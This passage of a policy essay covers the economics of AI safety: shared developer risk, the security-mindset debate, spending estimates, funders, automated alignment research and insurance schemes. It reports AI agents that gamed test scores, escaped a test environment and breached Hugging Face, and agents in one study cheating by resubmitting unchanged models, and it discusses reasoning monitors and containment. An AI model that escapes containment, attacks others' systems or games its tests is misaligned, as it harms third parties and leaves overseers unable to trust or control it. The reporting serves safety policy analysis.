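Still, the second case is safer than the first, even though its least careful developer is five times as dangerous. The efforts of the other nine reduce the total risk, which they wouldn't do in a pure weakest-link good, so spreading a safety method is worthwhile even if one developer refuses it. If these are annual risks, even the third case becomes dangerous over time. Ten developers, each at 0.1% a year, would have a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster over ten years.

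#### What the independence assumption hides

Developers use similar training methods, so their systems may share the same flaws. Suppose that in the first case, the only possible cause of disaster is a single flaw that has a 1% chance of existing and would affect all ten developers' systems. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1% instead of 9.6%, but if it happens, all ten systems fail together. The average number of disasters is the same.

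Published research can make developers' risks depend on each other, because many of them may adopt the same method. Suppose a free method reduces the risk for each of ten developers to 0.1%, but there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw that raises everyone's risk to 50%. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 2%, and half of that comes from the flaw. OpenSSL carried the same kind of shared risk, and a single mistake in it exposed a large share of the world's websites. This is a reason to fund several different methods, as well as people who look for faults in the popular ones.

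Developers also react to one another. If careful companies release their products later, customers may go to a careless competitor, which can then afford to build larger systems. But careful developers might also help contain a careless one's mistakes. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July attack in hours, which would normally have taken days.

#### Why a developer might not adopt a free method

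Publishing a method saves other developers from having to discover it, but using it may still require more computing power or make their product slower or less capable. Alignment researchers call these drawbacks an alignment tax. Human-feedback training had a negative tax because it made chatbots more useful, so it spread easily. A method that makes an agent stop and ask permission may be less popular with companies that sell agents on their ability to work alone.

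Adoption can fail even inside the company that developed the method. Before July, OpenAI was already using AI monitors to check the reasoning of models in much of its frontier training, but not on the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a hindsight estimate by the company responsible, but it suggests that wider use of monitoring was needed, not only more research.

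### The dispute over the "security mindset"

Researchers also disagree about whether the habits of computer security suit alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for them in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017).

Yudkowsky describes a program that accepts 1,000 characters of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs, and supposes that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second until the end of the universe almost certainly wouldn't find one of these, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one quickly. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from optimisation rather than from the attacker's hostility. By optimisation he means any process that searches hard for a particular result, which can reach states the designer never imagined.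 An AI system that searches for ways to achieve its aim is such a process, even if it isn't hostile.

He then distinguishes ordinary paranoia from the security mindset. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will steal the password file, so he encrypts it and hides the key. A programmer with the security mindset asks what would happen if the thief succeeded anyway, and relies on fewer assumptions by storing only a scrambled version of the passwords that even the system can't unscramble.

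For AI, this means a design shouldn't depend on guesses about what the system will be able to do. A developer who worries that a system could suddenly improve itself overnight should have it suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a person has checked it, rather than try to estimate how fast it might improve. Likewise, the system should need an operator's approval before it uses a new method, because an operator who has to step in to block one may be too slow.

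#### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that these intuitions mislead people about machine learning, because most fields aren't like computer security and machine learning has oddities that fit no older field. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a neural network usually does little damage, but swapping two steps of an encryption procedure usually ruins it. Combining parts of different models, or doubling a model's size, often works well. Larger models also tend to be more robust, unlike larger programs, which tend to have more flaws.

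Pope's main argument is that training has no adversary. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to get around it. But Pope considers a training technique that gives an AI system acceptable values 99% of the time very close to a full solution, because the training process won't change to defeat it. Users do try to trick finished models into misbehaving, but the models aren't trying to trick themselves, and a model that wants to keep its values will avoid situations that might corrupt them. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but thinks researchers should aim to avoid creating one, because no design is likely to withstand every possible hostile intelligence.

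Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating a hostile system, so he and Pope disagree mainly about how hard that is. One reply to Pope is that training, though not hostile, is a search for any model that scores well. If most such models are misaligned, a developer has to look for flaws in a training plan before using it, much as a security engineer would. Pope's optimism makes more sense if most of them are acceptable.

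Whether a 99% success rate is good enough also depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. Ten developers who each use Pope's technique once, with independent results, have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one misaligned system. That risk may be tolerable if people will notice the misaligned system and retrain it, or if the aligned systems can keep it in check, but it is far too high if one failure is irreversible.

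#### What the incidents add

For years this dispute rested mostly on analogies. In November 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticised a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for relying on parables instead of evidence. The July attack provides some evidence, and parts of it support Yudkowsky. In pursuit of a test score, the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI says 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no model had ever solved. It seems that an agent with an impossible task and a lot of computing time will search in places its developer didn't plan for.

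But OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced elaborate cheating fits Pope's view just as well. He expects a system to do more of whatever it is rewarded for, so the remedy is to stop rewarding cheating. And some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left without joining in.

Evidence is mixed on whether the problem becomes easier as models improve. Only the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped when it identified its target as real, though Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic also says that as models advance, it becomes harder to monitor them and reduce their cheating.

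The dispute affects what public funders should pay for. If Pope is right, a good training method could work for years, like a vaccine against a disease that doesn't mutate. If Yudkowsky is right, funders should expect to pay continually for people to attack each new method, as they do in computer security.

### Containment and intended aims

The two fields have most in common in containing systems and responding to incidents. Since July, OpenAI has isolated its test environments more strictly and now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. A bank's security team would recognise these measures, because they limit the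 damage from an intruder whether it is a person or an AI agent, and whatever its motive. Public money spent on better isolation or open monitoring tools would therefore help both fields.

Containment also has limits. OpenAI had tested the environment that its agents escaped from. An agent that books travel or repairs software needs access to real systems, so the more useful it is, the less its developer can isolate it.

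Computer security has much less to offer on how to give a system the intended aims, because defenders don't design their attackers. OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. It also found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This large improvement in one known behaviour comes from changing the model's circumstances, and it doesn't show what the same model would do in others. OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different, and Anthropic says the most worrying behaviours are still difficult to find before release. A developer could copy every security measure OpenAI has adopted since July and still not know how to train a model that won't try to get around them.

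## How much is spent on AI safety and how much would be justified

Even if markets spend too little on AI safety research, working out how much would be enough requires a separate calculation. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate this amount with the methods American agencies use to judge ordinary safety rules. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year, about $290 billion for the US, would be justified in most of the cases he considered.

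### Jones's estimate

When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of GDP.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones admits the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

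The simple calculation gives the value of removing the risk, but not how much risk a given sum would remove. Jones's model adds this. In slightly rearranged form, the risk that remains after the spending is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT)

where:

- **δ₀** is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything (1% in Jones's baseline).
- **φ** is the share of that risk that money could ever remove (half).
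- **ξ** is the share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove (half).
- **s** is the share of GDP spent each year.
- **T** is the number of years before the danger arrives (ten).

In the model, the danger arrives only once, and people care only about their own survival, which each values at about 180 years of average consumption. The table shows how the best level of spending changes with the assumptions.

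| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 10% of the removable risk | 0% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

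Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Jones did not count future generations in these runs.

### A problem with the percentages

These percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. In the baseline, 15.8% of GDP is about $13,400 per person a year, or $134,000 over ten years. That spending reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. People would pay about four times what the reduction is worth, and more than the $100,000 that removing the whole risk would be worth.

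The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of survival in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods, so it counts only a tenth of the cost. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The corrected formula gives about 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5% instead of 1%, and about 5% if the risk is 1% but people also value one future generation. So spending 1% of GDP is justified on purely selfish grounds only if the risk is higher than in Jones's baseline or the spending is more effective.

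This doesn't make safety research a bad purchase. Jones's formula bases the value of the first billion dollars on what $29 trillion would achieve, and nobody has evidence about that. It is easier to ask how much risk a particular budget would have to remove to be worth its cost to Americans:

| Budget | Cost per American | Share of a 1% risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, once | $30 | About 1/3,400 |
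| 1% of GDP for ten years ($2.9 trillion) | $8,500 | About 1/12 |

A research programme costing $10 billion could pass this test even if it was very unlikely to succeed. Spending 1% of GDP would be justified only with much more confidence in the research.

### Risk, effectiveness and slower growth

Jones's 1% is low compared with AI researchers' estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But people who build AI systems aren't necessarily good at forecasting extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%. Nobody can check any of these numbers against past cases, and the amount of spending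 that would be justified changes by a factor of ten or more depending on which one we use.

The effect of spending is even harder to estimate. In Jones's original results, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 7.2% if spending a full year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, and it falls to zero if that spending would remove only about 15%. So people who disagree modestly about effectiveness could disagree about whether to spend 7% of GDP or nothing. Some spending might increase the danger, for example if a company releases a system that it would have held back without a new safety technique.

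The model also assumes that AI will be developed and estimates only how much to spend on making it safer. Slowing growth would be a separate cost. Suppose AI would add two percentage points to American growth, and a one-year delay leaves GDP 2% lower for the next ten years. The delay would cost about $5.8 trillion, or $17,000 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it removed about a sixth of a 1% risk. The delay could also postpone medical advances. In an earlier paper, Jones found that if AI reduces mortality, people might reasonably accept fairly large risks to get it.

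The Covid comparison fits a slowdown in AI development better than a research budget, because the 4% of GDP was mostly economic activity that people gave up. It shows that a society will accept a large loss to avoid deaths, but not that laboratories could use that much money well.

Someone who accepts Jones's valuation of life might still prefer to spend the money elsewhere. A commenter on a forum post about the paper pointed out that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the $10 million that American agencies use to value a life. This is a good objection to treating AI safety as the best use of a donation, but it is less relevant to the decision Jones had in mind, which is how a government should protect its own citizens.

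### What philanthropies spend

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing fast. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

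The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares the main funders, using a slightly different count for Coefficient Giving:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | The first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess from the grants announced so far |
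| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its own plan |

Including a few smaller funders, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder may give to another, which then makes its own grants. Some of it isn't for AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants at $34.3 million, of which about $29 million went to AI. A commitment made in 2026 may also pay for several years of work, as with Coefficient Giving's $68 million for the research group Epoch AI, which covers three years.

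### What governments and developers spend

There is no comparable count for governments. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, estimated that companies, governments, universities and charities together spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research. That estimate assumed $100 million for all the world's government AI safety institutes. Britain's institute, probably the best funded, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, which would be most of that $100 million. Government programmes can also include philanthropic money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, $5 million of which came from Open Philanthropy.

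Developers may well spend more than anyone else, but they don't publish a total. An old estimate in McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put safety spending at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese multiplied the number of safety researchers at these companies by their average pay, then doubled the result to cover other costs. McAleese thought the estimate was probably too low, because the large companies use far more computing power than the non-profits on which the doubling was based. All four companies have also grown a lot since then.

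A better estimate would require each company to disclose how many people work on safety and how much computing power they use. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman systems. Fortune reported the following year that the research team never received it, and outsiders had no accounts they could check. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety spending, because a company could report a large or small budget depending on whether it included human-feedback training.

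### The "$100 million" estimate

People still quote a figure of about $100 million for the world's spending on AI safety. In October 2025, Impatient_Longtermist's pseudonymous post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) compared 2024 spending of "just over $100m" with Jones's results and concluded that the US alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

The post gives no source for the figure, but it almost certainly comes from McAleese, whose table for 2024 adds up to $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy provided $63.6 million of that, more than half. The table covers grants from charitable funds, the National Science Foundation and two industry programmes. It leaves out developers' own staff, government institutes and most university research, so it does not estimate total global spending.

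McAleese's total was probably too low even for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving now puts its own 2024 commitments at $168 million, which is more than that total. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, presumably on a much broader definition.

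The forum post's figure of 3,000 is now useful mainly as history. One percent of American GDP is about 160 times the $1.8 billion expected from philanthropies worldwide in 2026. That gap is still huge, but it compares worldwide philanthropy with a target for total American spending, and Jones's model doesn't properly support the 1% target.

### AI investment and cybersecurity

Far more money goes into AI itself than into AI safety. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Cybersecurity also gets much more money than AI safety. The research company Gartner expected organisations worldwide to spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. For the same year, the White House requested about $13 billion for civilian agencies' cybersecurity, and the Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion for its activities in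 cyberspace.

| Spending | Approximate amount | What it mostly buys |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety philanthropy, 2026 | $1.8 billion | Research, training and policy work |
| Climate philanthropy, 2023 | $9–15 billion | Research, advocacy and projects to cut emissions |
| US federal cybersecurity requests, 2025 | $27 billion | Protection of government systems, and military operations |
| Information security worldwide, 2025 | $213 billion | Protection for the organisations that pay for it |
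| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2026 | $725 billion | Data centres and chips, including some for ordinary cloud services |

AI safety philanthropy equals about 0.25% of the four companies' capital spending. This is not the share of AI money that goes to safety, because it leaves out the companies' own safety work and because a data centre lasts for years, while a researcher's salary must be paid every month. Capital spending is best used as evidence of what the industry could afford. The companies could match all AI safety philanthropy for 2026 with less than one day's capital spending.

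The cybersecurity total is even less comparable, because most of it is spent on private goods, and nobody has added up what AI developers and their customers spend on the equivalent. Grants for open AI safety research are generous compared with the support for OpenSSL, since the companies that offered funding after Heartbleed promised only a little over $1 million a year in total. Climate philanthropy is the fairest comparison in the table, because it also funds a global public good. It is now perhaps five to eight times as large as AI safety philanthropy, down from about twenty times.

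### Would more money buy more safety?

Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is now the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by one of its grantmakers, makes the same case. It says dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but too few people could assess projects or find founders for new ones. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would often go unspent for another year.

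One commenter found this hard to believe, and named five established organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million immediately. The grantmaker replied that such groups may want a wider range of donors, may be waiting for a review, or may have uses for the money that are worthwhile but not among the best. Both could be right, because existing groups can use some extra money quickly, while a tenfold increase would need new organisations and people to run them.

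Large grants are already going to such organisations. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the second grant 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is sensible if powerful systems may arrive within a few years, but it makes mistakes more likely. It will take years to find out what this money achieved.

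#### Automated researchers

If AI safety research is limited by a shortage of experienced people, AI systems might do some of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and concealing uncertainty.

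For each failure, AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A separate AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent uses the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
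4. A separate program scores the trained model on several safety tests and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
5. The agents share the results and try again.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a safety test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

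Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was very unequal. The humans had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck, and the human participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. The study gives good evidence that agents can search cheaply through many methods, but little evidence that they have better ideas than people.

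The search is cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Where a reliable test exists, funders can now spend more and get a great deal of research without hiring more researchers.

Many of the most worrying failures have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even honest AI agents could produce research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a developer falsely confident that its next system is safe. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. No method they reported relied on cheating, but they warn that a system that pursued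 high scores more strongly could tamper with the tests.

#### Who can use them

The study's code and tests are public, and its main experiments used models that anyone can download, so a university group could repeat much of it by renting a chip and paying for access to Claude. The group couldn't repeat the part that matters most to developers, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been training the model to do well on that same kind of audit, so the result may exaggerate how safe the model would be in use.

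Outside researchers also depend on developers for the agents. A developer can raise the price, keep its best model for its own staff, or add safeguards that block legitimate work, as happened when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack. More of each grant would also go to the developers.

The cost could rise quickly as well. Half an hour on one chip was enough for these ten failures, but Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to study them. A developer can run those experiments on chips it already owns, while a university would have to rent chips.

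## Who could pay for AI safety and by what means

Taxpayers, donors and AI developers could all pay for more safety, and the best choice depends on the problem. A university that can't afford to run long experiments on a developer's best models needs a grant, but a grant to researchers won't make a developer use published safety methods that it has been ignoring.

| What goes wrong | Means | Who mostly pays |
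|---|---|---|
| Nobody funds knowledge that everyone could use | Grants and public laboratories | Taxpayers and donors |
| Each organisation knows only its own flaws and accidents | Sharing bodies, incident reports and flaw disclosure | Members or taxpayers |
| Outsiders bear the harm | Liability and compulsory insurance | Developers, through damages and premiums |
| One careless developer endangers everyone | Rules and audits | Developers, with taxpayers funding enforcement |

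### Grants and public laboratories

The Advanced Encryption Standard, from computer security, is a good precedent for public funding. In 1997, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers from any country to submit an encryption method, and they spent the next three years trying to break one another's entries. Two Belgians won with a method that anyone may use for free and that now protects much of the world's internet traffic. NIST paid for the contest but not for the invention of the method, so the public got a best-shot good cheaply.

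Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models and does its own research, is the leading public laboratory in AI. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives researchers grants of up to £1 million. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. If these used all the £27 million available, they average about £450,000 each. Many researchers evidently want to do this work, though the number of applications doesn't show how many of the rejected projects were good.

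Some of that money came from outside Britain. Australia's AI safety institute and Microsoft contributed, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This is a small example of the pooling that Barrett recommended for goods that no country will pay for alone.

The American equivalent is much weaker. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of NIST known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired and fired a director within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. An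 evaluation that only officials can read is a club good, because it may help the government protect its own systems but can't help a hospital choose an AI system.

Officials at the centre now report informally to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead the centre to soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope it will bring more money and influence. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

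#### A joint international laboratory

In 2025, Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund, which governments could run as a "CERN for AI Safety" or as a looser programme of grants. Fox calculated that if 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes each added 1% of their government research budgets, global spending on alignment research would rise almost tenfold. Countries without leading AI companies might join in return for access to models. Fox accepts that alignment may be impossible, but thinks governments would want to know that too.

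One weakness of the comparison with CERN is that a few companies already own the most capable AI systems, whereas CERN's member states together built an accelerator that their physicists needed and none of them had. A joint AI laboratory would have to build rival systems at enormous cost or persuade the companies to let its staff study theirs. It would also take time to set up. CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957, four years after the treaty was signed. Adding money to existing funds such as the Alignment Project would be quicker.

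### Sharing flaws and accidents

Often the useful knowledge already exists, but only one company has it. After a worm spread to thousands of computers in 1988, the US Defense Department paid for a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and pass on warnings. Many countries now have a similar team. In the late 1990s, the US government also encouraged industries such as banking and electricity to form information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), closed groups whose members tell one another about attacks.

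In *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010), Moore judged these centres useful but limited. Companies speak more freely in private, but outsiders then miss the warning. Voluntary sharing also fails when the information is something a company sells. Security companies that removed fraudulent banking websites didn't share their lists of such sites with one another, which made the response much slower.

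Moore had better evidence for compulsory disclosure. By 2010, 44 American states required organisations to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. The states passed these laws at different times, so researchers could compare fraud rates before and after, and they found a small but statistically significant fall in fraud. Companies that reported a breach also lost some of their stock-market value, which gave other companies a reason to be careful.

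#### What exists for AI

The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's closest equivalent to an ISAC. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. This information is a club good, so a developer outside the forum can keep making a mistake that members already know about.

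The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a separate AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to warn operators of critical infrastructure about AI-related security threats. This would help a power company prepare for attackers who use AI, but it would be less useful to a developer that wants to know whether a rival's agents have started to cheat on tests.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Members of Congress from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the caucus will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence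 agencies. Those contacts may get Congress a quick answer, but a permanent team of investigators would be more dependable.

Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI model have fewer options than those who find one in a web browser. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, but the finder may have to contact each company separately. Some companies' terms of use also forbid the kind of testing that revealed the flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a central body that would send each report to every developer affected. These measures would cost little compared with the research itself. The central body would do for AI roughly what the CVE catalogue of flaws does for other software, but it would need steadier funding than CVE has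 had.

### Liability and private insurance

Better information doesn't help much when the developer knows about a danger but other people will bear the harm. Liability makes the developer pay afterwards, and rules set requirements beforehand. Moore cites economic research that found the two work best together, because they fail in different conditions. Rules work badly when the regulator doesn't know what standard to set, and liability does when companies avoid being sued or can't pay the full damages. All of these conditions held in cybersecurity, and they plausibly hold for advanced AI.

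Software companies have mostly avoided liability for flaws in their products. Moore opposed making them liable for every flaw, partly because a student might stop contributing to free software for fear of a lawsuit years later. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids that problem by exempting free software that people supply outside any business. From 9 December 2026, it is due to treat other software, including AI systems, as a product whose maker can be liable for injuries and damaged property. In the US, the White House's new task force is considering how far existing liability law covers AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

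There is also a good argument for holding developers liable when their customers misuse a model. Moore summarises the legal scholars Lichtman and Posner, who favour making a third party pay when the wrongdoer is beyond the law's reach and the third party is well placed to detect or prevent the harm. An anonymous fraudster with no money meets the first condition, and a developer that can monitor its own servers meets the second. The argument is much weaker for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can no longer see what they do with it.

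#### What cyber-insurance achieved

A company that can be sued will often buy insurance, and the insurer then has a reason to make it more careful. Cyber-insurance grew more slowly than expected. A conservative forecast in 2002 put the market at $2.5 billion by 2005, but in 2008 it was only a fifth of that. Insurers couldn't easily judge a firm's security, so they based premiums on things like its size, and a careful firm saved little. They also worried that a single flaw in Windows could bring claims from many customers at once, so they wrote exclusions that made the policies less useful.

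The market has since grown to roughly $15 billion a year. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many insurers began to require basic protections such as a second step at login. Insurers can therefore improve security, but it took them about twenty years and large payouts to do so. Nobody would want to wait for catastrophic losses from AI before insurers required similar precautions.

#### Trout's case for a mutual insurer

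In 2025, Trout examined when insurance makes an industry safer. Insurance gives customers less reason to be careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. But insurers want fewer claims, so they may inspect customers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover some practices or fund safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

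Trout thinks it can be larger for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Ordinary insurers tend to exclude such risks, so governments would have to intervene. Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers a few leading developers and catastrophic risks, and forbids a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. The requirement would work best alongside a law that makes the developer pay whether or not it was negligent. The ideal insurer would be a single specialised mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers.

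The earlier example of five developers shows why a mutual insurer would pay for shared research. A project costs 250 and is worth 200 to the developers together and 400 to everyone else, so the developers turn it down. If the developers were liable for harm to outsiders and fully insured against it, the project would reduce insurance claims by 400.

- If five insurers each cover one developer, each saves 80 in claims and none of them will pay 250.
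- If one insurer covers all five, it saves 400 and gains 150 by paying for the project.
- If that insurer is a mutual, its owners also get the 200 the project is worth to them as developers, so they gain 350 in all.

If a single insurer covers all developers and funds safety research, no developer can free-ride, because every developer's premium includes part of the research cost. With competing insurers, one that funded the research would have to raise its prices, while rivals that paid nothing would also see their claims fall.

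American nuclear power companies have owned such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, for decades. It requires its members to belong to an industry safety institute that inspects their plants, and it considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. This precedent is encouraging, but the mutual mainly covers damage to members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, which members would have a strong interest in preventing anyway.

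Insurance doesn't fully solve the judgment-proof problem, because an insurer pays for losses only up to the limit of its policies. It also has no financial reason to worry about human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### A government insurer and quadratic funding

Governments end up paying for disasters too large for private insurers, so they may as well charge for that coverage in advance. The US has done this for nuclear power, but it based the fee on each plant's maximum output, so operators could not lower their fees by running their plants more carefully.

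Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a fee that depends on the risk. In the proposed programme:

1. The government regularly surveys experts, including those at AI companies, about how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster.
2. It combines their answers with its own estimate of the damage to set a scale of fees.
3. A developer training a model above a certain size pays the fee for each training run.
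4. The government spends some of the money on safety research.

Trout would reward honest answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict that 10% of the group will put a certain risk above 1%, and 30% actually do, those 30% earn a reward. Someone with private evidence of danger has reason to think that others have seen similar evidence, so an honest answer is likely to be more common than most people expect.

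A developer would still want to understate the risk so that it pays less. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and making sure that most of the experts are independent. The survey lets a developer reveal how dangerous it thinks its models are without revealing how they work, which inspectors might need to see. But the survey only collects experts' beliefs, so the fee will be wrong if they all share the same mistake. The fee will also depend heavily on which experts the government asks.

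Calling the programme insurance is also a little misleading for the worst risks, as Trout acknowledges, because a government couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction. For those risks, the fee is a tax on dangerous training runs, like a Pigouvian tax on pollution.

#### How quadratic funding works

Trout would use the fees to top up what developers themselves give to research projects. The method, quadratic funding, comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019). If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives a total of

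F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

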